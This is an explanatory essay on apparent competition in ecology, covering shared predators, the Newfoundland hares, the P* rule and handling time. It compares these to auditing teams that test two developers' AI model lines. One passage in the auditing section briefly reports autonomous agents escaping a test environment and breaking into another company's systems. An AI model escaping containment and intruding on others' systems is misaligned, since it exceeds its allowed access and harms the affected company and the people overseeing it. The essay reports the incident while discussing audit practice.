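# Apparent competition and shared auditors: does testing one AI model line reduce the failures found in another?

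## What is apparent competition, and what does it have to do with auditing AI models?

Apparent competition is a term from ecology for the harm that two prey species do each other because the same predator eats both. The two species may never meet, and they may eat different food. When one becomes common, it feeds more predators, and the extra predators hunt the other one too. The ecologist Robert Holt coined the term in *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities* (1977) and defined it broadly, as any case in which the presence of either species lowers the other's numbers in the long run, by whatever route. Ecologists now usually use it to mean a harmful effect that passes through a shared natural enemy, as Holt and Bonsall explain in *Apparent Competition* (2017).

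AI auditors can be in a position somewhat like the predator's. Suppose two companies build AI models independently, and one small team of specialists looks for dangerous flaws in both companies' models. Work on one company's models may then change how many flaws the team finds in the other's, even though the companies are otherwise unconnected. Whether that happens, and whether the number rises or falls, depends largely on how the auditors spend their time. Ecologists have studied the corresponding question about predators for decades.

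### The hares of Newfoundland

Until the 1860s, the island of Newfoundland, off the east coast of Canada, had one species of hare, the large arctic hare. Between 1864 and 1876, people released a smaller species, the snowshoe hare, for food and hunting, according to Joyce (2002) in *Impact of hunting on snowshoe hare populations in Newfoundland*. Hunters now take up to two million snowshoe hares in peak years. The arctic hare lives mainly on mountain barrens, high plateaus and bare stretches of coast. Hearn (2012), in *The Status of Arctic Hare (Lepus arcticus bangsii) in Insular Newfoundland*, gives a very rough estimate of 5,000 to 20,000 animals. By the usual account, the arctic hare also lived in many of the island's woods until the snowshoe hare arrived.

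Naturalists offered three explanations for the retreat, each involving a different way one species can harm another. J. P. Howley suggested in 1913 that snowshoe hares drove the arctic hares off by aggression. Ecologists call this kind of direct obstruction interference. Two writers around 1960 thought instead that the snowshoe hare was better at exploiting the winter food that both species needed. This is resource competition, in which one species harms another by depleting a shared supply, even if the two never meet. Bergerud (1967), in *The Distribution and Abundance of Arctic Hares in Newfoundland*, then proposed that plentiful snowshoe hares had fed a growing population of lynx, which eliminated the arctic hares from the woods by preying on them.

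All three explanations would produce the same map, with snowshoe hares in the forest and arctic hares on the barrens. Robert MacArthur, a leading ecologist, had already used this pattern as evidence of competition. Holt retold the story as "The Case of the Missing Hares" and preferred the predator explanation, but conceded that all of the evidence was circumstantial.

Lloyd Keith and various co-workers then spent years testing the explanations, mostly on small islands off the Newfoundland coast. Interference had the least support. Fitzgerald and Keith (1990), in *Intra- and inter-specific dominance relationships among arctic and snowshoe hares*, paired the animals and watched which gave way. The arctic hare dominated in 84 of 85 pairings, including those in which the snowshoe hare was heavier.

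The evidence for competition for food was also weak. Barta, Keith and Fitzgerald (1989), in *Demography of sympatric arctic and snowshoe hare populations*, stocked six islands with one species or with both. Sharing an island made no difference to survival, breeding or winter weight. But most of the arctic hares confined to forested islands starved within one to three months, whether or not snowshoe hares were there. This also weakens the case for predation, because lack of food could by itself explain why arctic hares are absent from forest. But Small, Keith and Barta (1992), in *Demographic responses of arctic hares Lepus arcticus*, later followed 19 arctic hares on two islands that were about 80% forest, and most gained weight over the winter. They spent a disproportionate share of their time on the scattered patches of barrens. Broken forest can apparently support arctic hares if it holds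 no snowshoe hares and no mammalian predators.

The evidence for a shared predator is stronger, though the predator thought to be mainly responsible has changed. In *Demography and ecology of the arctic hare (Lepus arcticus) in southwestern Newfoundland*, a 1987 field study, red foxes accounted for most natural deaths. In *An experimental study of red fox predation on arctic and snowshoe hares*, Small and Keith (1992) exposed both species to foxes on three islands, and the foxes killed arctic hares at the higher rate. Hearn's report also describes four arctic hares that wildlife staff moved in 1969 to Brunette Island, which had no predators. Ten years later the island held an estimated 800 to 1,500 hares, or 40 to 75 per square kilometre, compared with about one per square kilometre at a study site on Newfoundland. This was not a controlled experiment, but the difference in density is very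 large.

Both lynx and foxes became more numerous after the snowshoe hare arrived, so each step in the explanation has some support. Holt and Bonsall now think the red fox was probably responsible and the lynx may have played a minor part. But it is still uncertain how far the arctic hare retreated, so the hares illustrate apparent competition without proving it. Small and Keith call the arctic hare's earlier status unclear, and they attribute its present range to poor use of forest food as well as to foxes.

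### How predators respond to prey

Three features of a predator's behaviour decide how much one prey species affects another, and each has a rough counterpart in an auditing team.

The functional response is how one predator's catch changes as prey become more common. C. S. Holling (1959), in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism*, treated it as a basic component of predation. O'Donoghue, Boutin and colleagues (1998), in *Functional Responses of Coyotes and Lynx to the Snowshoe Hare Cycle*, measured it by following tracks in the snow for eight winters in the Yukon, in north-western Canada. A lynx killed between 0.3 and 1.2 hares a day, depending on the winter. The catch rose as hares became more common, then levelled off.

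It levels off partly because of handling time, the time a predator spends on one capture and cannot spend searching. Holling illustrated this with a blindfolded assistant who picked sandpaper disks off a table. With more disks, the assistant found the next one sooner, but each disk still took as long to handle, which limited the rate of collection. Actual rates can be much lower than the limit set by handling time. NIMBioS's *Type II Functional Response*, a teaching page from an American institute for mathematical biology, describes a predatory stinkbug that should attack about 15 beetle larvae a day, based on laboratory figures. In the field it attacked about two, even where larvae were abundant, so something other than handling time was limiting it.

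The numerical response is the change in the number of predators through breeding, survival or arrival from elsewhere, such as the increase in Newfoundland's lynx and foxes. It tends to be slower than the functional response, since a lynx can kill more hares this week, but it takes longer for kittens to grow up or for other lynx to arrive. The usual argument for apparent competition depends on this slower response, because the harm to the second prey species comes from the additional predators.

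Predators also switch, hunting whichever prey is currently more common and leaving the rarer one alone. Bergerud (1983), in *Prey Switching in a Simple Ecosystem*, described Newfoundland lynx that lived on snowshoe hares until the hare population crashed, then turned to caribou calves. Switching gives the rarer prey some relief, and under some conditions it reverses apparent competition, so that each prey species lowers the predation on the other. Ecologists call this apparent mutualism.

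### What an auditing team does

An auditing team is the people and tools that search an AI model for failures. Some teams work inside the developer, including "red teams", which attack the model on purpose, and others are outside evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more strictly, for checks of a leading developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with access to non-public information. The wider sense is more useful for asking how model lines share auditors' time, because red teams and outside evaluators do much of the same work.

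What counts as a failure? Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that an audit should cover into four groups:

- deliberate misuse, such as help with a cyberattack
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as pursuing the wrong goal
- lapses in information security, such as theft of the model or of users' data
- social harms that emerge through use, such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm

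A stolen model is mostly a failure of the company's security, so the other three groups matter more for counting flaws in the model itself. Auditors judge a model against the developer's own claims and policies, regulations, and good industry practice. An answer that breaks one company's policy may be acceptable under another's, so counts from two developers are hard to compare. A latent failure is a flaw in the model that nobody has found yet.

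In simplified form, the work has four stages: search, confirm, report and retest. During the search, testers give the model questions and tasks, look for unwanted behaviour, and inspect the model's internal workings if the developer lets them. Before a release, they work to the launch deadline. Afterwards, they also follow up incidents and user complaints. Testers then try to confirm any suspicious result. The model can answer the same request differently each time, so they repeat it, vary the wording and check that the fault is not in their own test. Next, they write up the finding in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it, and the developer can correct factual errors. When the developer changes the model, the team tests it again to see whether the fix works.

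The last stage is ongoing because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews, in addition to periodic deep assessments and automatic monitoring.

The time auditors spend confirming and reporting failures is their handling time, because a tester who is reproducing one fault for a developer is not looking for the next. Retesting is only partly handling time, since testers spend hours on known failures but can find new ones along the way. Automated tools can take over some of this work, but if they speed up only the search, people have more candidate failures to confirm, and the delay shifts from searching to confirming.

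Finding a failure takes skilled people time. An audit may require knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and Brundage and colleagues expect that some organisations will have to work together to cover all four. How much auditors can find in an hour also depends on what the developer provides. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send queries and read the replies did not.

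Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. More queries and a bigger network helped more than deeper access for measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people, but access was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The same effort can therefore yield very different results on different tasks, which makes hours a poor measure of how much an audit finds. Because the auditors were automated, the experiments reveal little about how many hours a human team would need.

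Real investigations can be tightly constrained. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

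### Two developers and one team

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, share no code, training data or customers, and neither tries to obstruct the other. Each releases a series of models under one family name, called a model line. Their only connection is a team of, say, six people who test both lines. If B releases a model with many latent failures, what happens to the team's findings in A's line?

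The answer may depend on whether a line's detection rate means the number of failures found per week or the share of its latent failures found by a deadline such as the launch. These can move in opposite directions. If a new model has twice as many flaws as the last, a team may find more each week but still find a smaller share by the launch. Indirect coupling is any change in one line's detection rate that the other line causes through the shared team. Causation matters here for the same reason it did in Newfoundland. If findings in A's line fall after the team takes on B, the team may be overstretched, but A may also have built a better model or given the testers less access.

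The ecological terms are easy to get backwards because being caught is bad for prey, but catching a failure is good for the public. If failures are the prey and auditors the predator, apparent competition would mean that the team finds more failures in each model line because of the other. The worry that a busy team finds fewer corresponds to apparent mutualism, in which flaws in B's models help keep flaws in A's from being found.

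Findings in A's line could fall if the team stays at six people and takes the days it spends confirming B's faults from testing A. They could rise if B's fees or a run of alarming discoveries let the team hire, and the new testers give some of their time to A. They might barely change if A's contract reserves two testers for A whatever happens elsewhere, or if the team had hours to spare. The outcome depends on whether and how quickly the team can grow, and on how it divides its hours between the two lines in the meantime.

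## How does a shared predator make two prey species scarcer?

A predator that lives entirely by hunting needs a certain amount of prey to keep its numbers steady. When prey are more plentiful, the predators multiply and eat into the surplus. When prey are scarcer, some predators starve and the prey recover. So in the long run, the predator's needs determine how much prey there is. If a second prey species arrives, the two have to fit within roughly the same total, so each ends up rarer than it would be if the predator ate nothing else. This is the core of Holt's 1977 argument.

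### The general result

Holt first made the argument without saying anything about how the prey grow. Call the densities of the two prey species R₁ and R₂, and the density of the predator P. The main assumption is that food alone limits the predator, so its growth rate per head depends only on how much of each prey there is:

(1/P) dP/dt = F(R₁, R₂)

Here dP/dt is the rate at which predator numbers change, and dividing by P gives the change per predator. The function F combines the predator's functional and numerical responses.

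At equilibrium predator numbers are steady, so F = 0. Many combinations of prey satisfy this: a lot of species 1 and a little of species 2, or the reverse. On a graph with R₁ along the bottom and R₂ up the side, these combinations form a line, the predator's zero-growth line. Above the line the predator increases, and below it the predator declines. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the line:

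dR₂/dR₁ = − (∂F/∂R₁) / (∂F/∂R₂)

∂F/∂R₁ is the change in the predator's growth rate when species 1 becomes slightly more common, and ∂F/∂R₂ is the corresponding change for species 2. If the predator gains from both species, both terms are positive and the slope is negative, so more of one prey at equilibrium means less of the other.

In a place with only species 1, the system settles where the zero-growth line meets the bottom axis. In a place with both species, it settles further up the same line, where R₁ is lower because the line slopes down. By the same reasoning, species 2 is scarcer when species 1 is present. Someone who counted the animals without knowing about the predator would think the two species were competing.

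This conclusion fails only if a predator does worse when it has more to eat. Holt remarked that extra food "acts like a poison" for such a predator, and knew of no published equation for predator growth with that property. The general result doesn't give the size of the effect or show whether both prey species survive. Working those out also requires equations for the prey.

### A worked example

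Holt borrowed a model that MacArthur had built to study competition among predators. For two prey species, the predator's equation is

(1/P) dP/dt = B(a₁b₁R₁ + a₂b₂R₂ − C)

and each prey species i (1 or 2) follows

(1/Rᵢ) dRᵢ/dt = rᵢ(1 − Rᵢ/Kᵢ) − aᵢP

The symbols other than P and R have these meanings:

- a is the attack rate, the fraction of a prey species that one predator catches per unit of time
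- b is the food value of one captured animal
- C is the food that one predator needs per unit of time to survive and replace itself
- B converts surplus food into growth in predator numbers
- r is the prey's growth rate per head when it is rare and there are no predators
- K is the prey's carrying capacity, the density at which it stops growing when there are no predators

Without predators, each prey species grows logistically, with growth per head falling in a straight line from r when the species is rare to zero at K. Predation reduces this rate by aP. The attack rate a is constant, so predators never get full or change their preferences. Neither prey species appears in the other's equation.

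Take r = 1, K = 1000, a = 0.01, b = 1 and C = 2, and start with one prey species. Predator numbers are steady when the food each predator catches equals the food it needs:

0.01 × 1 × R = 2, so R = 200

At that density the prey grows at 1 × (1 − 200/1000) = 0.8 per head. Its own numbers are steady when predation removes exactly that much:

0.8 = 0.01 × P, so P = 80

A single prey species therefore settles at 200, with 80 predators. The factor B does not affect these numbers because it changes only how quickly the predators respond.

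If a second species with the same values arrives, the predator still needs 2 units of food, so the two species together must number 200, or 100 each. The original species therefore falls by half, even though the two prey never interact directly. At 100, each species grows at 1 − 100/1000 = 0.9 per head, which supports 90 predators.

Ten extra predators, an increase of one eighth, can halve a prey population that is already far below its carrying capacity, because thinning it further speeds up its growth per head only a little. Predation per head rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the prey's growth per head matches that only once its population has fallen to 100.

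Predators can catch fewer animals of a species even as each animal's risk of being caught rises. With one prey species, the 80 predators together take 0.01 × 200 × 80 = 160 animals per unit of time. With two, the 90 predators take 90 of each, or 180 in all. The catch of the original species has dropped from 160 to 90, although each remaining animal is more likely to be caught. Similarly, an auditing team could find fewer failures per week in one model line while finding a larger share of that line's failures.

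Adding more prey species increases the number of predators only slightly. With ten identical prey species, each settles at 20 and there are 98 predators. Adding more identical species could never raise the number of predators above 100. Holt explained this by overexploitation, in which a predator with a very broad diet keeps all of its prey so scarce that it limits its own food supply.

### Which prey survives: the P* rule

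Real prey species differ. Suppose the second species has r = 0.7, with everything else as before. When it first arrives it is too rare to crowd itself, so its growth per head is simply r − aP. It can increase only if

r/a > P

The ratio r/a is therefore the largest number of predators a species can withstand. For the newcomer it is 70. The resident species already supports 80 predators, so the newcomer's growth rate per head is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and it disappears. A larger carrying capacity would not help, since carrying capacity hardly matters to a species that is very rare.

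Without the other prey, the same species would have survived alongside the predator. Its population would have settled at 200 with 56 predators, below its limit of 70 predators. *Effects and biological consequences of the predator-mediated apparent competition II* (2025), a mathematical study, explains that a predator with only one kind of prey tends to starve before it can eliminate that prey. A second kind of prey removes this protection because it keeps feeding the predators while the first kind declines.

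Lotka (1925) described an example from fishing in *Elements of Physical Biology*, long before the term "apparent competition" existed. He pointed out that a rare fish living alone would be protected by its scarcity, because nobody could make a living by catching it. But if a common fish keeps the trawlers in business, the rare one is "gathered in with the same net that is cast primarily for common species" (quoted in Holt and Bonsall). The numerical response here is economic, because boats keep going out as long as the total catch pays.

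The calculation gives a general rule. A single prey species settles at R = C/(ab), the density that just feeds the predator. Putting this into the prey equation gives the number of predators it supports, which ecologists write as P*:

P* = (r/a) × (1 − C/(abK))

If species 1 supports more predators than species 2 can withstand (P* for species 1 exceeds r/a for species 2), species 2 dies out. No species can support more predators than it can withstand, so the loser always has the lower P*. This gives the P* rule, which says that when a shared predator drives out one of two prey species, the survivor is the one that supports more predators on its own. In *Holt (1977) and apparent competition*, Schreiber and Křivan (2020) compare this with a well-known rule for species that compete for a single resource, under which the winner is the species that can push the resource to the lowest level.

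A species with the lower P* does not have to die out, though. Give the newcomer r = 0.85, so that it can withstand 85 predators. Since the resident supports only 80, the newcomer gets in, and the two then settle at about 173 and 27, with 83 predators. The outcomes so far are:

| Second prey species | Density of first species | Density of second species | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 80 |
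| Identical (r/a = 100) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Weaker (r/a = 85) | 173 | 27 | 83 |
| Weakest (r/a = 70) | 200 | 0 | 80 |

The same formula also implies that a richer environment can eliminate a prey species. Suppose enrichment doubles the carrying capacity of both species, to 2000. The first species now supports 90 predators by itself, and the other, which can withstand only 85, dies out because most of the benefit went to the predators. Holt and Bonsall cite a laboratory case in which two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* lived with a virus that attacks it. One strain used food better and the other partly resisted the virus. As experimenters enriched the food supply, the resistant strain replaced the other. The two strains were also competing for food, so this is not a pure case of apparent competition, but the shift was in the direction the theory implies.

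Several prey species can also together exclude one that could live with any of them alone. For example, a species that can withstand 85 predators survives alongside one strong species that supports 80, but dies out if a second strong species raises the number to 90. Holt called this "diffuse" apparent competition. Its cause is hard to identify because no single species is responsible.

Surprisingly, a prey species can support more predators when it becomes harder to catch. If the first species in the example evolves defences that halve its attack rate, from 0.01 to 0.005, its population settles at 400 and supports 120 predators rather than 80. The predators had been overexploiting the species, and catching it less easily lets its population recover to a more productive level. Any other prey species that can withstand only fewer than 120 predators would then decline. Holt showed that this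 happens whenever predation takes more than half of a species' maximum growth rate, as it does here (0.8 out of 1).

Holt showed that a community of many prey species and a shared predator returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance if all of its species can coexist. Seno (2025), in *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system*, proved that with any number of prey species, the community always ends up at one particular equilibrium, whatever numbers it starts from, as long as the predator can persist. The prey species with the highest r/a survive, and all those below some cut-off die out. The proof requires only that each species grows more slowly as it becomes more crowded, so growth need not be logistic.

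Seno also gave a test for whether the predator can persist. For each prey species, the test uses the number of offspring one predator could produce in its lifetime if that species were its only food and were at carrying capacity. The predator persists if these numbers add up to more than one. Two prey species can therefore support a predator that neither could support alone. If K is 150 instead of 1000 in the worked example, the number is 0.75 for each species, so a species living without the other would have no predators and stay at 150. With both present, the total is 1.5, so the predator persists and both species fall to 100.

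Seno expects such a community to drift towards one of two states over long periods, as species die out and others arrive. Either the surviving prey species all withstand the predator about equally well, or only one is left. In the second case, an ecologist might mistake the predator for a specialist, although it would have eaten the other species too.

### What the argument assumes

All of this depends on food limiting the predator. If something else does, such as a shortage of nest sites, extra prey cannot raise predator numbers. In the worked example, a predator population held at 80 would leave the first prey species at 200 regardless of what other prey were available. Holt considered predators that waste energy fighting each other, which weakens apparent competition, and predators that have their own predator. In the second case, the top predator's needs fix the number of middle predators,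 and the prey species no longer affect one another, provided attack rates stay constant.

The predators also need time to increase in number (a numerical response). On the day the second species arrives, there are still 80 predators, so the first species is in no more danger than before. The increase can come entirely from predators moving into the area. Holt and Bonsall describe a case in which beds of an invasive Asian mussel attracted snails that drill through shells. The snails also ate native clams nearby, and clam numbers fell.

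The argument compares equilibria, so it can be misleading when population sizes never settle. Seno proved that populations in the simple model do settle, but models with more realistic predators often produce cycles. Predators that get full or switch between prey can weaken or reverse apparent competition, especially in the short run.

The basic model also assumes that prey have no refuges. Holt found that if every species has a refuge that always protects some individuals, the predator cannot eliminate any of them. If only some species have refuges, the P* rule can give the wrong winner. Suppose the weakest species from the example, which can withstand only 70 predators, has a carrying capacity of 2000 and burrows for 300 animals. The protected animals keep breeding, and their surplus leaves the burrows and feeds the predators. On its own, this species now supports about 131 predators. The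 first species, which won before, can withstand only 100, so it dies out.

### Experiments with insects

A direct test must run for several generations, so that the enemy's numbers have time to respond, and must rule out ordinary competition. Insects are convenient for such tests, particularly when the shared enemy is a parasitoid. A parasitoid is an insect, usually a wasp, that lays its eggs in or on another insect, the host, which the young then eat alive. Each successful attack produces new parasitoids, so their numbers depend closely on the supply of hosts.

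The cleanest test is a laboratory experiment that Bonsall and Hassell described in *Apparent competition structures ecological assemblages* (1997). They kept two moths that infest stored food, the Indian meal moth and the Mediterranean flour moth, with a parasitoid wasp that attacks both. The moths lived in separate cages, so they could not compete for food. Each moth persisted with the wasp when that pair was on its own. When the experimenters connected the cages so that wasps could pass between them, the flour moth died out. A fuller account by Bonsall and Hassell, *Population dynamics of apparent competition in a host-parasitoid assemblage*, reports that the flour moth's numbers swung more and more widely before it died out in all eight replicates. The meal moth and the wasp persisted.

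The flour moth lost all eight times, and the moths could affect each other only through the wasp, so this is about as strong as evidence for apparent competition gets. But the P* rule failed. It predicted that the meal moth would support more wasps on its own than the flour moth would, and the meal moth apparently did not. Holt and Bonsall attribute the flour moth's defeat to its slower development, which gave it a lower overall growth rate (r). That fits the part of the theory in which r matters. They suspect that the rule failed because the simple model has no life stages, lasting fluctuations or movement between cages. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism much better than it supports the rule for predicting which species wins.

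In the wild, ecologists usually add or remove one host and watch the effect on another. Van Nouhuys and Hanski (2000), in *Apparent competition between parasitoids mediated by a shared hyperparasitoid*, worked in the Åland islands of Finland, where a small wasp parasitises the Glanville fritillary butterfly. A second wasp attacks the first wasp's cocoons. The researchers once put out cocoons of another species that the second wasp also attacks and that does not compete with the first wasp for hosts. The natural populations of the first wasp then declined where the extra cocoons had been. Holt and Bonsall describe a sharp drop the following year.

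In a Belize forest experiment published in 2004, ecologists ran the test in reverse, by removing prey. They had already mapped which of 84 parasitoid species attacked which of 93 species of leaf miner, insects whose larvae tunnel inside leaves. To remove a fly and a beetle that both fed on one shrubby vine, they pulled up the vine along six 500-metre stretches of forest track. In six alternating stretches they removed the same amount of other vegetation. If apparent competition was occurring, species that shared parasitoids with the fly and the beetle should have benefited from their removal.

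About a year later, parasitoids were killing about half of the related flies on other plants in the control stretches. Where the vine had been removed, the flies' odds of being parasitised were roughly 40% lower, and the flies were more common. A beetle that shared its enemy with the removed beetle also suffered much less parasitism, but the estimate was imprecise and the beetle's numbers did not clearly rise. The ecologists removed a plant rather than the insects alone, so the loss of the plant itself might have contributed to these results. They thought this unlikely because the vine made up less than 0.01% of the plant matter at the site.

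These experiments each followed a few chosen species. In *Apparent competition drives community-wide parasitism rates and changes in host abundance* (2016), Frost, Peralta and colleagues asked whether apparent competition is strong enough to predict what happens across a whole community. They studied caterpillars and their parasitoids in New Zealand, along edges where pine plantations meet native forest.

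The ecologists collected caterpillars at eight sites over two summers and reared them to see which parasitoids emerged. For each pair of caterpillar species, they calculated what share of the parasitoids attacking one had grown up in the other. If most of the parasitoids that attack species A come out of species B, a boom in B should harm A, while a boom in A may have little effect on B. They then counted caterpillars twice at 16 other sites. Between the counts, a helicopter sprayed 2.5 hectares of plantation at eight of these sites with an insecticide that kills caterpillars but spares their adult parasitoids. The ecologists forecast each species' later parasitism from its earlier rate of parasitism, the parasitoids it shared with other species, and the changes in the numbers of all the other caterpillars.

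The forecasts explained 15.6% of the variation in parasitism and 31.1% of the variation in how caterpillar numbers changed. Earlier parasitism alone predicted neither. Forecasts that used only caterpillar data from the opposite side of the forest edge also worked, but they added nothing to forecasts that used data from the same side.

These percentages leave most of the variation unexplained, but they are respectable for a forest where weather, food and other predators also matter. The results still call for caution, because caterpillars also became scarcer at the unsprayed sites, probably because invasive wasps were eating them, and spraying did not by itself change the overall rate of parasitism in the neighbouring native forest. The evidence is therefore the match between forecasts and outcomes for each species, rather than a simple difference between sprayed and unsprayed sites. Frost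 and colleagues also did not try to separate the effects of extra breeding by parasitoids from those of changes in where the parasitoids hunted.

But a similar experiment with leaf miners on oak found that more of one species helped the others. Holt and Bonsall cite a 1995 review of experiments on seashores between the tide marks, in which about a quarter showed apparent competition, which gives a rough idea of how common the effect is. Farmers may also benefit from apparent competition. Holt described a mite that lived largely on other food but also ate pest mites in peach orchards and appeared to keep them rare.

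### Why one species usually suffers more

Field studies rarely find that each prey species harms the other, although the general result implies it. Chaneton and Bonsall (2000), in *Enemy-mediated apparent competition*, reviewed 34 studies from land and fresh water. Only three showed harm in both directions. Ten documented harm to one species and no effect on the other, and the reviewers inferred the same pattern in another 16. The remaining five had too little data to tell. The laboratory moths also fit the one-sided pattern. Before the flour moth died out, the meal moth's presence harmed it, but the meal moth showed no detectable harm.

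The model produces lopsided effects whenever the prey differ a lot. In the example with the species that can withstand 85 predators, each species would number 200 if it were the predator's only prey. When they share the predator, the weaker species falls by 86.5% and the stronger one by 13.5%. Wild populations fluctuate from year to year, so an ecologist counting them could easily miss the smaller drop.

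The effect can also be exactly zero in one direction. Suppose predators catch the second species but gain nothing from it, as when a trawler hauls up fish it cannot sell. In the equations, b = 0 for that species. The second species is still harmed by the predators that the first one feeds, but it feeds none itself, so it has no effect on the first. The general result applies only when the predator benefits from both kinds of prey.

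Chaneton and Bonsall list several natural causes of one-sided harm: one species may be much more numerous, more nourishing, easier to catch or preferred by the predator, or the two species' numbers may peak at different times. But they also suspect that researchers have overlooked some two-way effects. Many experiments were short. Some manipulated only one of the two species, so they could not reveal harm in the other direction. Researchers may also have preferred to study the more conspicuous interactions. Chaneton and Bonsall could not yet tell how common truly one-sided harm is. *Indirect facilitation between prey promotes asymmetric apparent competition* (2022) points out that direct and indirect effects are often so mixed that ecologists still cannot work out why one prey species suffers more.

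One way to separate them is to compare animals with and without the shared enemy. Holt and Bonsall describe such an experiment in mice, where the immune system acts as the predator. Researchers infected the mice with a harmful strain of malaria and then with a milder one. The first infection suppressed the milder strain in all the mice, but much more in those with working immune systems than in those with deficient ones. The strains could compete for the mouse's resources in both groups, so the extra suppression points to the immune response. The effect was again strongly one-sided.

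## When does a shared predator protect its prey instead?

Apparent competition depends on extra predators, which take time to breed or arrive. Until they do, the same predators have more prey, and a predator eating one animal isn't hunting another. An abundant second species can therefore reduce predation on the first. This effect, called apparent mutualism, often lasts only until predator numbers catch up, but under some conditions it is permanent.

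### A predator's time budget

Imagine one predator hunting two prey species with densities R₁ and R₂. While it searches, it catches aR₁ animals of species 1 and aR₂ of species 2 per unit of time, where a is the attack rate. Each capture then costs it a handling time, h. If it spends a fraction S of its time searching, it catches aR₁S and aR₂S animals, and handling them takes ahR₁S + ahR₂S. Searching and handling together fill all of its time:

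S + ahR₁S + ahR₂S = 1, so S = 1/(1 + ahR₁ + ahR₂)

Multiplying S by aR₁ gives the predator's catch of species 1 per unit of time:

captures of species 1 = aR₁/(1 + ahR₁ + ahR₂)

Ecologists call this the disc equation, after Holling's sandpaper discs. R₂ appears only in the denominator, so each predator catches fewer animals of species 1 when species 2 is more abundant.

If a = 0.1, h = 0.5 and R₁ = 20, the predator catches 2/(1 + 1) = 1.0 animal of species 1 per unit of time when species 2 is absent. With 40 animals of species 2 present, its catch of species 1 falls to 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5.

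| Density of species 2 | Time spent searching | Captures of species 1 | Captures of species 2 | Total captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.29 | 1.43 | 1.71 |

Each predator eats more in total with each row down the table, but species 1 gets safer. The two species protect each other, though the more common one gives more protection than it receives. At a density of 40, each predator would catch 1.33 of species 2 if it lived alone, compared with 1.0 when species 1 is also present.

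The protection comes entirely from handling time. The predator need not prefer one prey or change its habits; it takes whatever it comes across. If h were zero, species 2 would make no difference. Prey that take longer to handle protect others more. For example, 40 individuals of species 2 would cut the catch of species 1 to 0.33 if each capture of species 2 took 1.0 unit of time instead of 0.5.

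The same formula shows how many extra predators would cancel the benefit. When 40 animals of species 2 halve each predator's catch of species 1, the number of predators has to double to put species 1 in as much danger as before.

### How long the protection lasts

When Holt added handling time to his 1977 model, he found that "over short time periods these prey species exhibit mutualism", but that the effect reverses in the long run if food limits the predators.

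Suppose each predator in the example needs one capture per unit of time to survive and replace itself. Twenty animals of species 1 are then just enough to keep predator numbers steady. When 40 animals of species 2 arrive, each predator's total catch rises to 1.5, but its catch of species 1 falls by half. Predators then multiply and prey decline until the catch per predator is back to 1.0. According to the disc equation, that happens when the two species together number 20. If they are identical, 10 of each remain, so species 1 has lost half its original population.

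Holt's explanation was that a predator short of food is never very full at equilibrium, so fullness can't protect its prey much. This requires each prey animal to provide more food than the predator needs to sustain itself while handling it (b > Ch, in the notation of the equilibrium model). Some prey may provide less. If each capture of species 2 yielded only 0.2 units of food, the predator would need more than that to sustain itself during handling, and the presence of 10 of them would let species 1 rise from 20 to 26. A perfectly efficient predator would ignore such prey, but real predators may not be able to recognize them. Holt and Bonsall describe parasitoids that waste eggs on poor hosts, which spares better hosts now and leaves fewer parasitoids in the next generation.

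The protection can be permanent if something other than food sets the number of predators. Holt assumed that a top predator keeps that number constant. In this example the number is 10, a and h are still 0.1 and 0.5, and each prey species has a maximum growth rate of 1 and a carrying capacity of 50. Species 1 alone settles at 30, where its growth per head (1 − 30/50 = 0.4) equals its losses to predators (0.1 × 10/2.5 = 0.4). If an identical species joins it, both settle at 40, so each remains more abundant than it would be alone.

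Fixed predator numbers alone would only remove apparent competition, and saturation alone protects prey only temporarily. In their commentary on Holt's paper, Schreiber and Křivan single out the combination of the two as the case in which short-term mutualism between the prey becomes long-term. A top predator could limit the predator's numbers, and Holt and Bonsall note that a shortage of some resource other than food could also do so.

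Many predators are between the two extremes, with food affecting their numbers but not fully controlling them. One reason is interference among predators, such as fighting. If each predator in the basic model loses 0.05 units of food for every predator in the area, a second identical prey species reduces the first from 467 to 280, a drop of 40% instead of 50%. With ten times as much interference, the drop is only 14%. Interference alone cannot reverse the effect, since more food still means more predators. But if interference is strong and predators also spend a lot of time handling prey, the time-budget effect can outweigh the increase in predators.

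Prey behaviour can matter too. Holt and Bonsall describe a 1987 model by Peter Abrams in which prey feed less when there are more predators. If each prey species would otherwise overeat its own food supply, feeding less benefits it. A second prey species that supports more predators can then help the first.

### Switching to the commoner prey

A predator that switches gives rare prey a further advantage. In the disc equation, the predator searches for both species at once. In a simple model of switching, it can search for only one at a time and divides its search time in proportion to how common each species is. With no handling time and a still at 0.1, the predator catches 2.0 animals per unit of time if only species 1 is present, at a density of 20. If species 2 is also present, at a density of 40, the predator spends a third of its search time on species 1 and catches 0.67 of them per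 unit of time.

But this rule would be bad for the predator. Suppose only two animals of species 2 appear alongside the 20 of species 1. The predator now spends an eleventh of its search on species 2, which it hardly ever finds, and its total catch drops from 2.0 to 1.84. Holt rejected the rule as maladaptive for this reason. A sensible switcher should turn to a new kind of prey only when it doesn't lose by doing so.

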